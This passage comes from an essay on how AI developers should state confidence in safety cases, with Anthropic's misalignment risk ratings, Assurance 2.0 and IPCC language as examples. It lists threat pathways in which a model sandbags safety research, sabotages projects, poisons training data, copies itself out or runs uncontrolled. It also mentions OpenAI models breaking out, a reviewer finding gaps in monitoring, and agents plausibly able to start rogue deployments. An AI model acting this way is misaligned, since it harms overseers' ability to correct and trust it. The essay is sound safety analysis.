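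The size of the change is harder to defend. Suppose "very low" means less than 1 in 10,000 and "low" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In the worked example, the argument alone gives a very low risk of 1 in 100,000, and allowing for argument failure raises it to 1 in 4,800, which is low, so a one-step change is exactly right. But if the risk given a flaw were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be about 1 in 500, and one step would not be enough. Anthropic published neither its doubt about the argument nor its estimate of the risk given a flaw, and as Mowshowitz points out, the labels have no strict definitions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether one step was too small, too large or about right.

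Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty about the models would justify a rating of "low" even for someone who broadly accepted the claims. But he doesn't accept that the arguments still supported "very low", because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and the overall risk can't be lower than that. Anthropic could reply that it uses "low" loosely in Claim 8, but then the final rating is no more precise. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the overall risk medium.

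The timing also raises the question of whether the July rating allowed enough for undiscovered mistakes. Anthropic's reasoning could already have been wrong before the incidents, which showed that this was more likely than the company had thought. If the rating had included a realistic allowance for such mistakes, finding a few of them might not have changed it.

### Threats that are not on the list

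Claim 7 is that considering the eight pathways in the August report is enough. In these pathways, a model deliberately does poor work on safety research in general, sabotages particular safety projects, hides weaknesses in code, poisons the training data of future models, copies itself out of the company, keeps running uncontrolled inside the company, undermines research at other AI developers, or undermines decisions in major governments. If a serious threat is missing from the list, Anthropic could be right about all eight and still have underestimated the total risk, much as the Castle Bravo designers underestimated their bomb's yield because they neglected lithium-7.

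Mowshowitz thinks the list of threats is useful but rejects the idea that "ruling these out rules out everything else too". Machine-learning researchers test a model on problems left out of its training, because a good score on familiar problems may not carry over to new ones. Similarly, a developer that lists eight threats and prepares for each has shown little about how it would handle a ninth. Its success would be better evidence if someone else had chosen the threats after the defences were in place.

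In 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating because of cybersecurity incidents that its list of pathways to catastrophe did not directly address. Mowshowitz also argues that much of the damage in the OpenAI models' break-out, including some corruption of the training process, was incidental, while Anthropic's pathways concern deliberate harm. These incidents show that serious misbehaviour can take a form the developer was not planning for. Because none of them was catastrophic, they don't show that the list omits a route to catastrophe.

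The list of pathways has also varied in length. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes nine in Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used eight in February 2026, six in April and eight in August. Some of the difference may come from grouping the same threats in different ways, but the number still shouldn't be treated as an established count of the pathways that exist.

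Anthropic can reasonably answer that no hazard analysis can cover every possibility. Some of the pathways it lists are also broad. A model planning an unforeseen attack might first need to copy itself or run without control, so defences against those two pathways would help against many others. This is a good argument for using the list to guide defences, but it gives less support to a claim that the remaining risk is low, because a model could cause harm incidentally without copying itself or running without control.

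A developer can estimate how many threats it has missed by asking two teams to list threats separately. Suppose one team lists eight, the other lists nine, and six appear on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's nine threats, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of all threats if the teams work independently. Its eight threats would then imply a total of about 12. The two lists together contain 11, so one is probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams share a blind spot. Monitoring can also depend less on the list. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's monitors should flag anything they can't make sense of, as well as the kinds of misbehaviour the company already has in mind.

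### If the argument is flawed

A flaw in an argument for safety is not by itself evidence of danger. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. Whoever calculates his chance of winning may have misunderstood the lottery, or it may be rigged. But there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so a possible mistake is no reason to raise the estimate. When an argument fails, people should return to what they would have believed without it, which for Bob is still that he has a tiny chance of winning.

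Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the worry that tiny risks would forbid everything hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. But those claims are largely about more capable future systems, and don't show that a model released this year is likely to cause a catastrophe.

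The risk from a current model lies somewhere between these cases. Unlike the pencil, a misaligned model has plausible ways to do serious harm, and Anthropic has listed eight of them. The most important possible flaw in Anthropic's argument is that models may be better at concealment than the company thought, which would make the risk higher than it estimated, whereas a mistake about the lottery could equally help or hurt Bob. But a model able to hide harmful aims may not have any, and a model with harmful aims may fail to achieve them. The risk if the argument is flawed should therefore be estimated from what is known about AI, rather than assumed to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 2.

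That argument might be flawed too, and so might any argument about that flaw, but this regress does not have to be damaging, because each extra layer of doubt applies only if all the previous layers have failed. In the worked example, a developer with no argument about how large the risk would be if its first argument were flawed is left with a worst case of 1 in 50. Suppose it then argues that this conditional risk is 1 in 100, with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about that too. Even if a catastrophe were certain when both arguments failed, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,650. If a third argument, with the same doubt, showed that the risk when the first two failed was only 1 in 10, the worst case would be about 1 in 4,000. Further layers would change little, so the developer could stop adding them once they could no longer affect its decision.

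Ord and colleagues also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. In one of their examples, allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong and the original figure is right, the best estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

### More than one argument

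The regress shrinks quickly only if the arguments fail independently. Separate arguments for the same conclusion also need to fail independently if they are to reduce the chance of error quickly. The black-hole analysis by Giddings and Mangano used three, and a critic has to find a problem with all of them. They argued that black holes from the collider would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth or other bodies. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

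The benefit is large if the arguments are independent. In the following table, each argument has a 2 per cent chance of being flawed. The risk is 1 in 100,000 if at least one argument is sound and 1 in 100 if all are flawed.

| Arguments | Chance that all are flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 1 in 4,800 |
| Two independent arguments | 0.04% | 1 in 71,000 |
| Two arguments with a 0.5% chance of failing together because of a shared premise | 0.52% | 1 in 16,000 |

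In the last row, the shared premise accounts for only a quarter of the doubt about each argument, but it makes a joint failure 13 times as likely as it would be if the arguments were independent.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright modelled a safety claim supported by two arguments, one from testing a program and one from mathematically checking it. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its original size, which is a real improvement but far less than the fiftyfold reduction in the table's second row. They also found that a second argument could sometimes lower confidence even when its evidence was entirely favourable. This can happen if good results make people suspect the method of checking. For example, a monitor that flags nothing in millions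 of agent sessions may be broken.

Anthropic bases its confidence in Claim 3 on the record of earlier models, the experiments with deliberate misalignment, the alignment assessment, and its view that misalignment is unlikely to appear in use without having appeared in training. In September, the company said the assessment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker evidence than the one for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. It did not think this greatly affected Claims 3 and 4, since "several convergent subclaims" supported each.

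That reasoning is weakened because the subclaims could fail together. Like Anthropic's April argument about Mythos Preview, they share the premise that the model is bad at hiding things. Losing a subclaim because a model had concealed something is therefore more serious than losing one because of limited use, since the same concealment could undermine the rest.

Anthropic's earlier case included an argument that did not share this weakness, based on Opus 4's limited capabilities. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter whether it can hide its aims. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report also considered Opus 4's behaviour and the safeguards around it, and concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR disagreed with a central claim, because it thought Opus 4 might do significant misaligned reasoning that the tests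 would not reveal. This only slightly reduced METR's confidence, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

More capable models have weakened that second argument. By November 2025, Bowman was saying that current models could "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. By August 2026, Anthropic's main claim about capability was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If that claim is wrong, it would also undermine the company's claims about behaviour and monitoring. Anthropic still has several arguments, but they are less independent of one another than they were when its models were weaker.

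Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess a risk while another tries to show that it is real, and that other people repeat the work with different methods. Anthropic has done some of this. It studies models' internal activity as well as what they write, so its assessment should depend less on models revealing their aims. A METR staff member also looked for ways round Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

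Outside reviewers may still depend on the developer for much of their evidence. METR's assessment of how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. Reviewers working this way could find a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning, but they might miss an error in the benchmark scores because both organisations relied on them.

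## How a safety case should state its confidence

Admitting that an argument may be wrong helps little unless readers can tell how much doubt there is and which steps it affects. People who rely on an overall judgement need a way to say how sure they are. Those who want the published argument to establish the claim need to see which steps are weak, and those who favour precaution need to know whether the risk could be high enough to justify another safeguard. These groups disagree about whether a number can express any of this.

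### An attempt to put a number on an argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence a safety case deserves. They took an outline case about cyberattacks, added hypothetical details, and assessed part of it with Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft controls. The developer first builds an argument in which each claim follows from the claims and evidence below it. The developer then looks for specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step, called defeaters, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

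Nobody can test a model for types of cyberattack that don't exist yet, so the outline relied on the company taking the model offline within seven days if attackers used it in a new way. Barrett and colleagues gave each step an invented probability, and gave another to the assumption that the evidence applies to real life. For example, a drill of the shutdown procedure is good evidence only if a real emergency would go the same way.

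| Step | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence that the evidence applies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the new attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They also gave 80 per cent to the assumption that no time passes between the steps. Multiplying all seven figures, which treats them as independent, gives a confidence of about 17 per cent that the company would meet its limit. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts without assuming independence. The doubts total more than 100 per cent, so this calculation can't guarantee any confidence above zero.

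These results depend on invented inputs, but Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95 per cent confidence overall would require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven inputs. This fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. It is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.3 per cent confidence that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons. Suppose answering the main doubt about detection would raise the first figure from 60 to 85 per cent, and answering the doubt about whether executives would follow the shutdown procedure would raise that step from 80 to 90. Overall confidence would rise from 17 to 25 per cent with the detection work and to 20 with the shutdown work. If the two take similar effort, a developer with time for only one investigation should choose detection, and this ranking doesn't depend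 on the other five figures.

Barrett and colleagues also tried to replace invented probabilities with estimates. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Because they didn't have time to recruit people, they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which played experts such as economists and policy analysts. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, this panel was better calibrated than forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

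The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was correct. It gave seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent, including the worries that serious attacks may stay secret and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. Ten repeats produced similar answers, so the procedure is reproducible, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts either. If 40 per cent of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 40 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which events are more likely. The panel may have this problem, since it gave nearly the same probability to seven very different doubts.

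Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust the absolute numbers, but that producing them improves a safety case because the developer has to write down assumptions that readers can then challenge. They thought the most realistic goal might be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks.

Many practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Of the 19 whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative view of these methods and only one had a positive view, according to Barrett and colleagues.

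### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a low-risk conclusion requires five claims to be true, and a developer is 95 per cent confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If the developer doesn't know how the claims are related, it can guarantee only 75 per cent, because there might be no case in which two claims are false together, and the five 5 per cent chances of error would then add up to 25 per cent. At best, the claims are all true or all false together, and its confidence stays at 95 per cent.

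A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, so a developer that is 77 per cent sure of its argument isn't predicting a 23 per cent chance of catastrophe. But the argument alone can't support a claim that the risk is one in a million. Under the conservative bound, which assumes that disaster is certain if the argument fails, the developer would have to report a risk of at least 23 per cent.

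In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stopped recommending either adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use, because the right calculation depends on how the claims are related. If testing leaves a 5 per cent doubt about a program, and a separate analysis of its code leaves a 10 per cent doubt, the two together leave only 0.5 per cent if they fail independently. If the claims cover separate hazards, a developer can average the confidence in each, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. If each step depends on the one before, as in the seven-day shutdown, multiplying is correct. Barrett and colleagues' three steps then give about 22 per cent confidence before any allowance for delays between them, so their case is still too weak under the correct calculation.

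Averaging confidence across the parts of a safety case can hide a fatal weakness in one of them. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods of calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them. In one method, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 per cent to 86 per cent. Anthropic's claim that its eight pathways are a sufficient list of threats has the same role in its argument about misaligned models, so a method like this could give a reassuring figure even if the list was almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby check the logic before they calculate anything, so they would not give a number to a case with such a doubtful list.

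### Finding and answering doubts

Numbers are secondary in Assurance 2.0. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want developers to consider and answer objections so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. The abstract of Rushby and Bloomfield's *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* recommends calculated probabilities mainly for assessing leftover doubts and for less critical systems, which would not include a model that might cause a catastrophe.

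A defeater can challenge the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the company's researchers because it scored below 85 per cent on CoBench, a test of diagnosing past engineering problems. Someone could challenge the claim by reporting that the model had run several long projects alone. They could challenge the evidence by showing that the model cut its investigations short, so its score understates its ability. Or they could challenge the inference, because nobody has checked that a model able to replace researchers would score at least 85 per cent.

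Developers often overlook the step from what they measured to what they want to know. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which suggested armouring the fuselage. The counts were accurate, but the statistician Abraham Wald realised that they covered only planes that had survived. Many planes hit in the engine had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

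In Assurance 2.0, an unanswered defeater makes the claim it challenges, and every claim that depends on it, "unsupported" but not necessarily false. The developer can show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt if the risk it poses is negligible. The developer must also consider the accepted doubts together, since ten minor doubts may be acceptable when a hundred are not.

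Bloomfield and Rushby's standard is very demanding for AI, because they think justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, and nobody has that for a large language model. Applied strictly, their method would leave most claims about a current model's aims unsupported. That may be the correct result, but a developer would still need a way to distinguish a claim with one awkward gap in its evidence from a claim with almost no evidence.

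Instead of stating a probability, a developer can count defeaters, which are doubts about the safety case's argument. If it has found ten and answered nine, it reports nine out of ten. The count is easy to check, but the unanswered doubt might matter more than the other nine. A developer can also score better by not looking hard for doubts, because each new one lowers the score until someone answers it. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby tie confidence to the severity of the doubts as well as their number, which is better, but somebody has to judge the severity.

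That judgement shouldn't belong only to the people who wrote the case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what we already believe. Barrett and colleagues suggest having opponents look for defeaters, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They mention that outside reviewers of a missile defence system found it might launch a missile by accident. They also compare the process to a trial, where the prosecution and the defence are biased in opposite directions. That comparison assumes the two sides are evenly matched, but an outside reviewer with ten working days and the developer's own data is at a disadvantage against a company that has studied its model for months.

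### The case for ranges

If a developer does give a number, it can use a range to show what it doesn't know. In the example of the five claims, "between 75 and 95 per cent" is accurate, whereas "77 per cent" relies on an unstated assumption that the claims are independent. The range can be wide, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of two separate lines of evidence for one claim, each giving 49 per cent confidence. Together they give 74 per cent if they are independent, but the figure could be as low as 49 per cent if they address the same doubts, or as high as 98 per cent if they address entirely different ones.

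A range also shows whether a disagreement affects the decision. If a safeguard is worth adopting even at the bottom of the range, nobody needs to settle where in the range the true value lies. If it is worth adopting only near the top, the developer needs more evidence or has to explain how it weighed the two ends.

When the ends of a risk range differ by a large factor, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is an unsafe best estimate. Suppose a developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100. The logarithmic midpoint is about 1 in 3,000, but the overall chance of harm is the average of the two figures, about 1 in 200. Nearly all of this risk comes from the upper figure, so the developer should put most of its effort into justifying that figure.

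The ends of a range are arguably as subjective as a single number, and a developer can make a range so wide that no later evidence could contradict it. The best remedy is for the developer to include the probability in the claim and say how confident it is in that claim. For example, it might be 60 per cent confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 and 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a choice between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. A developer can publish both, and readers can use whichever their decision requires.

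### Words that readers understand differently

Developers usually state their confidence in words rather than numbers, and words can mislead even expert readers. Before the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, military planners told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. They reportedly meant odds of about three to one against, but the phrase can easily sound encouraging.

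The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, has tried to solve this problem with separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Its 2010 guidance for authors defines seven likelihood terms, including "very likely" (at least 90 per cent), "very unlikely" (at most 10 per cent) and "exceptionally unlikely" (at most 1 per cent). The confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and the guidance warns against reading that level as a probability.

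The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change shows why it helps to state likelihood and confidence separately. For a scenario with very high emissions, it gave a likely sea level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets behave. Coastal planners therefore learned both what scientists expected and which worse outcome scientists couldn't exclude. An AI developer could report a danger in the same way when its tests are saturated.

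Readers can misunderstand probability terms even when a report defines them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers' estimates were less extreme than the authors intended, lower for "very likely" and higher for "very unlikely". The estimates also varied widely and were related to the volunteers' views on climate change. Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson (2014) found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning but didn't remove the problem.

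Anthropic's labels are harder to interpret than the IPCC's because they are not defined by numbers. Borrowing the IPCC's scale would not help much, since its lowest category goes up to 1 per cent, far too high for a catastrophe. "Low" also does not specify whether the risk is per year or over the life of the model, or whether it is the total risk or only the risk this model adds.

"Very low but not negligible" implies an upper and a lower limit but gives no figure for either, so it is less precise than it sounds. One reader might reasonably take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and both figures are far above the limit of 1 in 10 million a year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The vagueness could also hurt the company, because readers who distrust the company may assume a much higher figure than it intended.

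"Low, with substantial uncertainty" is closer to the IPCC's approach because it states risk and confidence separately. Adding a range and a reason for the uncertainty would make it more informative. For example, averaging the three chemistry experts' ratings of Mythos 5.1 would hide how far apart they were, whereas an IPCC author would report low agreement. Developers should also avoid using "low" for both risk and confidence, because only low risk is reassuring.

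### Asking experts better questions

When tests are saturated, many of these estimates have to come from people, and the way a developer asks them affects the answers. The 16-person survey behind Anthropic's February conclusion gave respondents no way to report a small probability. A better survey would use the neutral wording that METR recommended, offer answers such as 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and ask everyone the same follow-up questions. Respondents should also answer privately before they discuss the question, so that a senior colleague doesn't sway the group.

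Some experts are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out his method for giving more weight to those who do it well. Experts first answer questions in their field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, they give a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. An expert whose ranges contain only 9 of 20 answers, rather than about 18, is badly overconfident and would get little or no weight. Among experts whose ranges contain about the right share of answers, the method favours those who give narrower ranges.

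Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this weighting with a simple average in 33 studies. They fitted the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination did better in 26 of the studies on a score that combines accuracy and precision. An AI company could use similar questions, such as how an unreleased model will score on a new test or what share of planted reward hacks a monitor will catch.

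The method can't show whether experts are good at judging very small probabilities. Checking someone's estimates of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of questions, and skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. Developers can partly avoid the problem by asking about separate steps, such as whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether a monitor would miss it. Each question is then about a more familiar probability, but combining the answers brings back two problems. The doubts about each answer accumulate, and several answers may depend on the same premise.

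### A worked example

In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The threshold covers two dangers, that a model could replace the company's researchers and that it could dramatically speed up progress. A safety case should treat them separately because the evidence for each differs.

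The version below uses the evidence Anthropic reported at the time, but the probabilities are invented. Suppose the developer announces in advance that it will call a claim established only if the whole estimated range for the probability that the claim is false lies below 5 per cent and no serious defeater is unresolved.

| | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos Preview can't do the work of all Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost | Using Mythos Preview won't double the pace of AI progress |
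| Scope | Use inside Anthropic over the next three months | Use inside Anthropic over the next three months |
| Chance that the claim is false | 0.5–3% | 5–40% |
| Confidence in the range | Medium | Low |
| Evidence that carries the weight | Repeated failures of judgement in everyday research and in an outside test | Staff reports of a fourfold productivity gain, and an estimate that doubling the pace would take about ten times more |
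| Open defeaters | Five of 18 staff thought the model could already do an entry-level job or had an even chance of doing so within three months | Nobody has measured how far extra output speeds up progress, or searched for contributions that staff overlooked |
| What would change the verdict | The model completes several month-long projects from a loose brief without correction | A trial shows that teams with the model reach research goals only slightly sooner than teams without it |
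| Expires | After three months, or when staff start using a stronger model | After three months, or when staff start using a stronger model |
| Verdict | Established | Not established |

The table omits the saturated tests because passing them barely changes the odds. The developer can accept the open defeater about replacement as minor, since an entry-level job is much easier than the work of the whole research staff. It can't accept the doubts about speed as minor, because without a measurement it can't rule out that research output affects progress much more strongly than Anthropic estimated. If it does, a fourfold productivity gain would be enough to double the pace.

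"Not established" is useful only if a developer can choose it without having to say that the model is dangerous. The developer could then acknowledge that the question is unresolved and make a precautionary classification, run the trial, or explain why it is going ahead without an answer.

Later events suggest that the split would have helped. METR found that, by October, AI had probably caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. That finding covers later, unreleased models, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold in April. But readers of the split version would have known that the claim about speed was the weaker half of the argument.

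An estimate such as "5–40%" is at first no more objective than a phrase such as "less confidence than for any prior model", but numerical estimates can be checked later. If a developer publishes 50 claims about thresholds and gives each less than a 5 per cent chance of being false, outsiders can count how many failed. More than a handful of failures would show that the developer was overconfident. Outsiders couldn't check the word "low" in this way, because it doesn't specify how many failures to expect.

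An expiry date makes that check easier, because the developer must then renew the claim or withdraw it. Readers also need to see what has changed since the last version. METR, for example, published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, with an appendix on the differences. It promised another update if Anthropic's public corrections materially changed METR's opinion.

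### Current practice

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, has several of these features. It assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers a stated period, 16 February to 16 March, which limits how far it applies to later models. METR also stated that, except where noted, the companies had not made it redact anything important to its conclusions.

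In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing about it. Much like "not established" in the worked example, this wording leaves the danger open without claiming that it has happened. Separating ability from motive also helps readers see what evidence would settle the question. But "plausibly" is even vaguer than "very low". One reader might take it to mean a 5 per cent chance and another 60 per cent, and a company would need very different safeguards in the two cases.

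OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

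Starting the safety case with training addresses part of the York researchers' complaint that AI developers write safety cases only to justify finished models. It also fits the risk better, because a model can cause harm inside a company before anyone decides whether to release it. But a developer can follow every recommended practice and still not know how much risk remains. It also has to state in its safety case what those practices achieve, how confident it is of that, and which doubts it couldn't resolve.

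OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes layers of protection from research to release, including sealed test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. The moves from research to use inside the company, and from there to release, would each be a natural point for earlier safety claims to expire. A finding that a model is safe to study in a sealed environment shouldn't be assumed to hold once thousands of employees can use it, nor should a finding about employees' use be assumed to hold for the public.
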